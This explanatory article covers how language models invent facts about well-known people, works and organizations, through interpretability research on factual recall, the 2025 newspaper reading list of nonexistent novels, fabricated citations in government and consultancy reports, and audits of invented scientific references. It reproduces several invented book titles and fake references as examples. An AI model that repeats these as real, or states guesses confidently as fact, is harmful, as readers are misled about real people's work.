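# Facts that language models invent about famous people, works and organizations

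## What the error is and how a language model recalls a fact

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting what comes next, and some of what they write is false. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations. Many concern obscure matters, but models also invent facts about famous people, works and organizations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy is a prominent researcher in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. When they made the same request about Josh Batson, a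 less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper without checking. Lindsey and colleagues trace the difference to internal activity that marks Karpathy's name as familiar and so weakens the model's tendency to decline.

The error occurs when a model recognizes the person, work or organization in a question, cannot produce the requested fact from what it learned in training, and answers anyway instead of saying that it does not know or declining to name an answer. The Batson exchange falls outside this definition because the model declined. An invented birthplace for a person the model does not recognize also falls outside it.

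A reader can see from the answer that the model did not decline, and a few easy questions will usually show whether the model recognizes the subject. Showing that the model could not have produced the fact is much harder because of how models learn and recall facts.

### Pretraining and post-training

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters in two stages. During pretraining, a program feeds the model an enormous amount of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody enters facts one by one, and no separate database holds them. Any information a model retains about Karpathy is there because it helped to predict text containing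 his name.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers adjust the parameters further, using example conversations and ratings of the model's replies, so that it answers questions, follows instructions and sometimes declines. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a name that Haiku did not recognize. When they gave the model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat format, it continued with pickleball. The name of a sport nearly always follows such words in ordinary text, so pretraining rewards a plausible guess. When they asked the assistant which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. On this account, post-training teaches a model that already tends to guess to decline in some cases.

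### The three steps of recall

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In "Beats Music is owned by Apple", Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation, and Apple is the object, which some papers call the attribute. The Karpathy question contains a subject and a relation (authorship of a paper) but not the object. A model has stored a fact if it can supply the object from its parameters, without looking anything up.

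It was unclear how a model gets from subject and relation to object until Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Both are transformers, the design that nearly all current language models share. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers (48 in the version of GPT-2 they studied, 28 in GPT-J). For every token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called a representation, which each layer updates. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information from one token's position to another's, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. The researchers disabled these components a few layers at a time and measured how much the model's predictions worsened, using about 1,200 sentences per model that the model had completed correctly.

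Recall begins with enrichment, in which MLPs in the early layers add related information to the representation at the last token of the subject's name. Geva and colleagues translated this representation into words to see what it contained. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Up to about half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Switching off several consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88%.

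Attention then carries information to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the next word. Information about the relation arrives first and information about the subject afterwards, in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the path from the subject cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%, and blocking the path from the rest of the sentence cut it by 35–45%.

Finally, the upper layers extract the attribute. The final position now holds the relation, which works like a query on the enriched subject, and attention retrieves the matching attribute. The researchers could observe this in 68% of GPT-2's predictions. Before extraction, the right answer ranked on average only about 1,000th among the words that the subject's representation suggested, so this step narrows the candidates considerably.

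The word lists also hint at how a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer. The list from GPT-2's representation of Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Enrichment adds information associated with a name, and not all of it is true of the person. Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers, and their models are small and old. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) traced wrong answers in two newer models and found that some arise through the same three steps, such as a Chicago birthplace for Barack Obama.

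### Absent, not retrieved or overridden

A language model can therefore give a wrong answer for several reasons. Its parameters may not contain the fact, they may store it in a form that this particular question does not retrieve, or a stronger association may override it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to distinguish facts a model has not encoded from facts it has encoded but fails to recall. To test for encoding of a fact such as Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club, they showed the model the original passage up to just before the object (here, the Boardwalk) and had it continue the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses were right. They then asked four questions without the passage, two for the object (where did Oasis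 first play?) and two in reverse (which band first played there?). The fact counted as recalled only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% directly. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11–12%. Missing a single reversed question can be enough for a fact to count as not recalled, so a looser rule would give lower failure rates. Recall was better for more famous subjects but still imperfect. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages but directly recalled only 84.6% of those. For the least viewed fifth, the figures were 94.5% and 63.3%. Calderon and colleagues had told the models to reply with only an answer, and fewer than 5% of responses were neither right nor wrong, so a failure almost always meant a false answer.

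Small changes to a prompt can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it usually gets right. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then altered the prompt. Mistral 7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific after an instruction to be entirely factual. Across three models and several kinds of prompt, 4–24% of these previously correct answers became wrong, most often when the prompt already contained mistaken answers to other questions. A further request for accuracy corrected between 9% and 51% of these errors, but only about 1–3% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. Rewording a question is therefore a rough way to test whether a model has stored a fact without inspecting its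 internals. If rewording reliably produces the right answer, the fact was stored. If several rewordings fail, it is more likely that the fact is absent, but this is not proof.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that frequent knowledge tends to override rarer knowledge. The rate of false answers rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the popularity of the competing knowledge relative to the rarer knowledge.

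A model can fail to retrieve a fact while a wrong answer competes strongly with the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Google's Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. Those answers alone would suggest that the fact was missing from the model, but its internal activity suggested that the fact was present.

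### Probes and AUROC

The researchers read that activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to pick out one property from the numbers inside a model. Theirs took the representation of a question together with a candidate answer, computed a weighted sum, and turned it into an estimate of whether the answer was right. They fitted the weights on other questions, so the probe could not simply memorize that Volvo Buses makes the B58. These are the scores for six candidate answers:

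| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability that the model generates it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | near 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | near 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | near 0 (lowest) | 0.465 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a common measure of how well a score tells two groups apart. For right and wrong answers, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

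Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the four wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so the AUROC is 3/8, or 0.375, which is worse than chance. By the probe's score, both right answers rank above all four wrong ones, so the AUROC is 8/8, or 1.0. But AUROC measures only the ranking and doesn't determine a cutoff. The highest probe score, for "Volvo Buses", is below 0.5, so a user who accepted only answers above 0.5 would reject all six.

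On average across three models, 7.2% of the questions that Gekhman and colleagues posed were like the B58 one. The model never answered correctly in 1,000 attempts, even though the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate. A probe shows that the model's activity contains some information, but not that the model uses that information when it answers.

### Popularity and co-occurrence

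Much of the research on these errors is about whether they depend on the subject's popularity, meaning how well known it is. The most direct measure would be how often the name appears in the training text, but most companies keep that text private, so researchers use public substitutes. Cheang and colleagues use monthly Wikipedia page views, while Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, use the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the subject.

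*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) compares page views with how often names appear in the training text of the OLMo models, some 7.4 trillion tokens that the models' makers have published. For people, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That figure is somewhat inflated because the sample combined the 200 rarest names with the 200 most frequent and left out the middle. Among the frequent names alone, the correlation was 0.56 for people, 0.28 for organizations and 0.16 for works of art. Among the rarest people it was practically zero. Page views can therefore separate famous names from obscure ones, but they are a poor guide to which of two famous paintings appears more often in a model's training text.

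Other substitutes agree even less. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of 0.34 between page views and how often a name occurs in a sample of Wikipedia's own text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.29 between counts in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counts in OLMo's training text. Two studies of popularity may therefore rank the same subjects differently.

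Co-occurrence measures how often two names, usually the subject and a possible answer, appear together, whereas popularity describes a single name. Ni and colleagues count the Wikipedia documents that contain both names. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) requires both in the same sentence. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, count the stretches of training text, as the model received them, that contain both. All of these measures only approximate how often the text states the fact, since an article can name an actor and a film together only to report that the actor turned the part down.

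A model can also recall facts that rarely appear in its training text. Merullo and colleagues found that a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average in the whole training text of OLMo-7B, yet the model named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five worked examples.

Some names appear in training text far more often than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that even among 215 countries and territories, a few appear constantly in OLMo-2's training text and many rarely do. The gap between a famous name and a particular fact about it can be even wider, since the name can occur millions of times and the fact once or never. In the Pile, the text collection behind GPT-J, Merullo and colleagues counted about 3.6 million occurrences of "Australia" but only 48 of "Caroline Bright",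 the name of Will Smith's mother. The collection therefore cannot link Will Smith to her by that name more than 48 times, however often it mentions him.

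## The 2025 summer reading list and official reports citing works that do not exist

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer recommended ten novels that do not exist, attributing them to real and mostly famous authors such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir. A freelance writer had asked a chatbot for suggestions and had not checked them. The outcome resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Karpathy, but the evidence is weaker because the prompt behind the reading list is not public and accounts differ on which chatbot the writer used. Lindsey and colleagues wrote the Karpathy question themselves and could inspect the model.

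### How the list reached print

The list took up a page of "Heat Index", a 56-page supplement of summer tips. The supplement was produced by King Features, a Hearst subsidiary that sells comics, columns and special sections to newspapers. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it on May 15, according to the newspaper's article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), and the Sun-Times ran it on May 18. King Features first said that a "handful" of publications had run it. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, reports that the company named only these two.

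Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer in Chicago, wrote much of the supplement. He described his work in a Washington Post interview, which the Indianapolis Business Journal also ran as *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*. He began in February, had a March deadline and did not know which newspapers would print the supplement. For the book list, he considered browsing the reader-review website Goodreads or calling local bookstores, but used a chatbot instead. He told the Post it was either ChatGPT or Claude. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, mention only ChatGPT.

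Buscaglia said that he had submitted his first draft, which King Features apparently accepted without substantive changes. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, which owns the Sun-Times, reviewed the supplement either. A spokesman said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the company had assumed a newspaper publisher would do its own editing. On May 20 the novelist Rachael King posted a photograph of the page on Bluesky, and it spread quickly. The first news report, 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, included Buscaglia's admission that he had used AI.

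### Ten novels their authors did not write

Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI* (2025) found that the first ten of the list's fifteen entries were false and the last five real. Hershberger (2025), in *Newspapers Run Fake Summer Reading List*, counted nine books without publication records. The list credited "Hurricane Season" to Brit Bennett, but Hershberger's count leaves it out, perhaps because real novels have that title. Book and Film Globe's *These Aren’t the Books You’re Looking For* notes that one is by Fernanda Melchor.

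The entry for Weir was "The Last Algorithm", in which a programmer finds that an AI system has become conscious and has secretly steered world events for years. Weir is known for *The Martian* and *Project Hail Mary*, novels driven by scientific problems, and both appeared in the list as predecessors of the new book. He also worked as a programmer before he became a novelist. The subject was a reasonable guess too, since as of 2026 Weir is writing a novel about artificial intelligence, though its title and plot are not public.

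The summer reading list credited Min Jin Lee with "Nightshade Market", a nonexistent novel about three women who meet through an illegal night market in Seoul. Lee moved from Seoul to the United States as a child. Her best-known novel, *Pachinko*, follows several generations of a Korean family in Japan who make a living from gambling parlors because they are shut out of much respectable work. The invented plot keeps the Korean setting and the interest in people on the edge of the legal economy.

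Both are profile-consistent inventions, which are false details that fit what is generally known about a subject. The table lists the other eight books alongside a real novel by each author. The plots come from Literary Hub's *Here are some real book recommendations based on those fake books*.

| Credited author | Title in the list | Plot in the list | A real novel by the author |
|---|---|---|---|
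| Isabel Allende | Tidewater Dreams | A family saga in a coastal town, with magical realism and environmental activism | *The House of the Spirits*, a family saga with magical realism |
| Brit Bennett | Hurricane Season | Natural disasters strain a family | *The Vanishing Half*, about twin sisters and their daughters |
| Taylor Jenkins Reid | The Collector's Piece | A journalist investigates a reclusive art collector | *The Seven Husbands of Evelyn Hugo*, in which a reclusive film star tells a journalist her story |
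| Rumaan Alam | The Longest Day | Guests find that they cannot leave a remote vacation compound | *Leave the World Behind*, about two families cut off in a vacation house |
| Rebecca Makkai | Boiling Point | A climate scientist's daughter campaigns against her mother's clients | *The Great Believers*, about the AIDS epidemic in Chicago |
| Maggie O'Farrell | Migrations | A photographer records the last migration of a bird species | *Hamnet*, about Shakespeare's family |
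| Percival Everett | The Rainmakers | A dealer in artificial rain begins to doubt his trade | *James*, a retelling of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* |
| Delia Owens | Salt and Honey | A coming-of-age story with a scientific element, on the salt flats of Utah | *Where the Crawdads Sing*, about a girl who grows up alone in a marsh and becomes a naturalist |

The plots fit Reid, Alam, Owens and Allende closely, but fit O'Farrell and Makkai poorly. Five of the ten plots centre on climate or weather, although none of those five authors is chiefly known for that subject. Some of the content therefore probably came from elsewhere, perhaps the prompt or a general pattern of what a topical novel in 2025 would be about. Readers who know the supposed author may also see a resemblance in almost any plot. A fairer test would be to ask people to match the plots to the authors without showing them the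 original pairings.

For "Migrations", the chatbot may instead have drawn on a real book and attached the wrong author, as in the Karpathy answer. Schmidt notes in *The Curious Case of the AI-Generated Summer Reading Roundup* that Charlotte McConaghy wrote a novel with that title. The 2020 novel follows a woman who tracks what may be the last Arctic terns on their migration, which is close to the plot given in the list.

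### Old books real, new books invented

The five real entries were Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse* (1954), Ray Bradbury's *Dandelion Wine* (1957), Ian McEwan's *Atonement* (2001), André Aciman's *Call Me by Your Name* (2007) and Jess Walter's *Beautiful Ruins* (2012). The newest was thirteen years old, which is odd for a 2025 summer reading list, as CBS News' *"Summer reading list" with AI-generated titles of books that don't exist* notes.

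One plausible explanation is that Buscaglia asked for new books. A model learns from text that its developers collected months or years before its release, so it may have learned a lot about an author but nothing about the author's latest novel. Allende and Reid published novels in 2025, *My Name Is Emilia del Valle* and *Atmosphere*, but a chatbot answering early that year without looking anything up would have had little chance of naming them. Weir had published no novel since 2021, so a chatbot asked for a new book by him should have said there was none or picked another author.

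The entry for Makkai fits this explanation less well. According to CBS News, the list presented "Boiling Point" as her follow-up to *The Great Believers*. Her actual follow-up, *I Have Some Questions for You*, appeared in 2023, early enough to be in the training text of many chatbots in use in 2025. The model may have stored the title and failed to retrieve it, like the models that Calderon and colleagues tested, but nobody can check this without knowing which model wrote the list.

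It is also unclear whether the authors' names led the chatbot to invent the books. In the Karpathy question, the name came first and the model had to supply a work. The printed list gives each title before its author. If the chatbot wrote the entries in that order, it may have composed a likely title and then added a likely novelist. The blurbs show that the model linked several of the names to real books, but not that familiarity with a name made it less likely to decline to answer.

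Other parts of "Heat Index" had similar errors. Beres and Warzel found that one article described Mark Ellison, who runs a forest therapy company in the Great Smoky Mountains region, as a manager at the national park there, though he had never worked for the park service. Another article quoted a Cornell University food anthropologist named Catherine Furst, who does not seem to exist.

### The authors' replies and requests to librarians

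"I have not written and will not be writing a novel called 'Nightshade Market,'" Lee wrote on X, in a post that Bauder quotes. Makkai also denied having written "Boiling Point", according to PEN America's *AI-Generated Fake Book Reflects Danger to Journalism*. Buscaglia took full responsibility, and King Features stopped working with him, saying he had broken its policy by using AI without disclosing it. Both newspapers removed the supplement from their digital editions. PRNEWS's *News Outlets Respond to AI-Generated Summer Reading List Insert* reports that the Sun-Times did not charge subscribers for the section and promised to label material from outside suppliers.

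Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, says in 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* that people had been asking his library for books invented by AI since late 2022, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5. He says the problem grew in the summer of 2025, when patrons began requesting titles from the newspaper list. This is one librarian's experience, and he gives no count of requests.

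*What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?*, a page that Canton Public Library staff posted in the library's online catalog, reproduces the list but gives the title of Weir's supposed novel as "The Lost Algorithm". Pages like this and the news coverage repeatedly put Lee's name beside "Nightshade Market". Most do so to say that the book does not exist, but a model trained on such text could still learn to associate the two.

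### Invented works by real academics

Official reports have contained similar inventions in their references. The people credited are specialists, much less famous than Allende or Weir, though often well known in their fields. Someone who asks a model for evidence on a topic, rather than about a person, leaves it to supply the author, title and journal, so a researcher's name may first appear in the model's answer.

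#### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

Among the official reports that cite nonexistent works, AI use is best documented in one by Deloitte, the consulting firm. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the firm to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for people receiving unemployment benefits. The work ran from December 2024 to June 2025 and cost about 440,000 Australian dollars (290,000 US dollars).

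Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed works he did not recognize. According to Accounting Times, he found more than a dozen fabrications attributed to his colleagues. They included several nonexistent works credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real law professor. The report also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. A reader without Rudge's expertise would have seen a real professor's name beside a plausible title and had little reason to check whether the work existed.

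Deloitte then corrected the report. Tadros and Karp (2025) write in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* that Deloitte removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes and rewrote the reference list. They report that the new version appeared quietly on the department's website on the Friday before a long weekend. On its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review Final Report* (2025), the department dates the update to September 26 and mentions only "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, which was the final installment of the contract, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

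BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government* reports that the corrected version names a "tool chain" based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The original version had not disclosed this. The disclosure shows which model Deloitte used, but not what its staff asked or which passages the model wrote. A tool chain can also include software that feeds documents to the model, so the false references may have come from the model's parameters alone or from a mishandled source document. Only the first would be a failure to recall a fact about a known academic.

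#### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published a draft national policy on artificial intelligence on April 10, 2026, after the cabinet approved it. On April 25 the news site News24 reported that some of the policy's sources were invented, including several academic journals it found to be "completely fictitious" (ITWeb, 2026). At least 10% of the academic references were false, according to DLA Piper's *Withdrawal of South Africa draft AI policy* (2026). The responsible minister concluded that AI was probably to blame.

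The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the next day, after an internal review confirmed the problem. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* quotes his statement, in which he said the problem was "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the policy's credibility. Public comments had been due by June 10. The formal notice of withdrawal followed on June 12.

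Malatsi called AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation", according to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). The case also fits the subject less well than Deloitte's, because an invented journal may not involve any familiar subject, whereas crediting Burton Crawford with a book she did not write is an error about a real person.

#### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

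On May 22, 2025, the US government released its "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, prepared by a commission headed by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS spent five days checking its 522 citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* reported that seven of the cited sources did not appear to exist.

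One of the seven named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper in *JAMA Pediatrics* about how American teenagers' mental health and drug use changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Keyes told NOTUS that neither she nor her colleagues had written it. She also said that her group had researched the topic. Fortune's *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (2025) reports that the link was broken and that the journal issue contained no such paper. McDuffie and Benadjaoud (2025) report in *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* that Keyes repeated her denial to ABC News.

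The reference is therefore false but consistent with her profile, like the plots credited to Weir and Lee. The match is easy to explain, since a person or machine choosing a likely author for a paper on teenagers' mental health during the pandemic might pick a researcher who studies that subject.

The White House played down the errors, according to Science's *Officials downplay fake citations in high-profile report on children's health*. The government also replaced at least one reference, according to iAfrica, swapping a nonexistent study on the overprescription of corticosteroids to children with asthma for a real study on a similar topic from the journal *Pediatrics*.

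The claim that a language model wrote these references is an inference, though a strong one. NOTUS also found broken links, wrong authors and wrong issue numbers, which careless people produce without AI. A complete reference to a nonexistent paper, with a title, coauthors and a journal issue, is much harder to explain as carelessness. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told PolitiFact (*MAHA report AI fake citations*, 2025) that without clear disclosure or verification, readers cannot know whether such information is based on real evidence.

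#### The World Bank's obesity report

The World Bank published "Nourishing Tomorrow: Addressing Obesity Through Food Systems in South Asia" in March 2025, and three of the report's four authors worked at the bank. It was in the bank's online repository for months before anyone publicly challenged its references. Muhammad Azam, an academic in Pakistan, came across it in a WhatsApp group for sports science researchers. At least 14 references were fake, according to *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*, an article by Retraction Watch, a news site that covers corrections and misconduct in research. After the site sent questions, the bank took the report down and began a review.

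Retraction Watch later mentioned the case among examples of hallucinated references in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), an article about the same problem in biomedical journals. "Hallucinated" is a reasonable label given how many references were fake, but it is based on the references themselves. They don't identify a model or show whether a real researcher's name prompted any of the inventions.

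## Audits of invented references in scientific papers

Rudge exposed Deloitte's false references by reading a single report. Several research teams have since checked millions of scientific references. Invented references can be counted at this scale because a cited paper either exists or does not, and public databases list most papers that exist. The broadest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and also measures who the invented references credit.

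### Counting references that do not exist

Zhao and colleagues used papers from January 2020 to August 2025 in four repositories. Three hold preprints, papers that researchers post without waiting for peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and the team used a random 10% sample of them.

Zhao and colleagues searched for the title of each reference in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to remove references to news articles and other non-academic sources and to correct titles that software had extracted badly. After another search, 1.54% still had no match. Finally, they searched for these in Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar listed the paper itself or showed at least three mentions of it, according to their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in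 the wild*. A single mention was not enough, because Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for an invented paper from the one article that cites it.

A reference without a match is not necessarily an invention. Even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a small and steady share failed to match because of garbled files or obscure journals. The researchers therefore did not label individual references as invented. They treated the earlier share as the normal error rate and attributed the increase since then to AI. In their regression, the probability that a reference has no match is

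α + γ + ε

where α is a constant, γ adjusts for journals and conferences that are always hard to match, and ε is the change since November 2022 in the month concerned. Multiplying ε by the number of references that month gives the estimated number of inventions.

| Repository | Papers | References | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
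| bioRxiv (life sciences) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (biomedical journals, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

The steepest rise began in mid-2024. For 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four repositories, assuming that the trend continued after August. Most of the increase came from papers with a few invented references among many real ones, which would fit with authors accepting some of a chatbot's suggestions without checking them. On arXiv, last authors on such papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers.

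This method would also attribute to AI the effect of any other change since 2022 that made titles harder to match. AI is still the most likely cause of most of the rise, because the arXiv subfields with more AI-written abstracts also had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The method also misses some invented references, because it accepts a title that merely begins with a real paper's title and ignores false authors if the title is real.

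### Audits in medicine, linguistics and computing education

Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, became interested in the problem after an AI tool added an invented reference to one of his commentaries. He missed it when he checked the references, but a journal editor caught it, he told 林 (2026) in a Chinese-language interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机*. His team then audited PubMed Central and published the results in *The Lancet*. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, they flagged individual references.

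An audit of about 2.5 million articles from January 2023 to February 18, 2026 found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. (The total of 4,406 in Retraction Watch's article appears to be a misprint.) According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references.

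Both audits show a sharp rise from mid-2024, but their totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. One reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number the database assigns to each article it lists, and excluded the other 23%. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many inventions were probably among the excluded references. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how many of its flagged references were truly fabricated, but not how many fabrications it missed. The team's count of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the full number, but nobody has confirmed the individual cases behind it.

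In two smaller audits, people made the final decision. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers all 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software compared the titles of references with several databases and flagged 2,950 papers, which the researchers checked by hand. They confirmed at least one invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

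Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, looked for invented references in research on teaching computer science. They started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021, narrowed these to 464 suspicious ones and searched for each by hand. Thirty contained demonstrably false details, and these came from 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026.

An invented reference does not prove that a paper's authors used a language model. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent 2024 paper on attacks against chatbots listed in Google Scholar, and at least two published papers cite it. An author could have copied that entry without using AI. Review removes few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the nonexistent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, and that 85.3% of those in bioRxiv preprints remain in the journal version.

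### Credit for prominent scholars and for men

To find out who receives credit, Zhao and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar for the names of authors cited in arXiv papers. Because many researchers share a name, the team counted only publications close in subject to the citing paper. They measured closeness with SPECTER2, a model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on similar subjects have similar lists.

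Since they had not identified individual inventions, they gave each unmatched reference a probability p of being one:

p = ε / (ε + u)

Here ε is the excess share of unmatched references in that quarter, and u is the unmatched share in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. If the unmatched share has doubled since then, p is 0.5. A second regression estimates how the credited authors differ from those in real references as p rises from 0 to 1.

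Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher on record, so models often invent the author along with the paper. When a name did match, the researcher had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. The share of male names was 6.4 percentage points (7.6%) higher, which implies a rise from roughly 84% to 91%, though Zhao and colleagues call the evidence on gender suggestive. Invented references also listed fewer authors and were 12 percentage points less likely to follow the custom of listing a senior researcher last.

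People also prefer to cite famous colleagues, and the real references in the comparison already reflect that preference. The invented ones go beyond it.

Sakai and colleagues found a reference to a nonexistent 2022 paper on AI for language learning, credited to Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, all established computational linguists. The link in the reference led to an unrelated paper by other people. Denny and colleagues found a reference to an invented study of beginners' programming mistakes, credited to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, who co-wrote the audit.

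They also found a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors. Denny co-wrote "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", which is about AI tools that write code. The reference gave the right title, conference and identifier, but listed David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox as the authors. All three are prominent in computing education, but none of them worked on the paper. An audit that checks only titles, like that of Zhao and colleagues, would count this reference as real. Of the 30 references, 17 combined a real title with false details, and all 17 included false author names.

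Researchers seldom learn that they have been credited in invented references. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that Sarah S. Richardson was surprised when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her about an invented citation involving her work.

### Whether fame explains the choice of names

One explanation is that when a model writes a reference on some topic, the likeliest names are those that appear most often in text about it, and these tend to belong to the best-known researchers in the field. Most citation styles put the authors before the title, so the model usually writes a name before any title. Topaz said in the interview that invented references typically fit the topic of the paper and carry the names of real, well-known researchers, though he gave no figures.

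Zhao and colleagues compared references within the same field, so differences between fields can explain little of their result. Otherwise, such differences could produce the same pattern without any preference for fame. Particle physicists, for example, publish far more papers than mathematicians.

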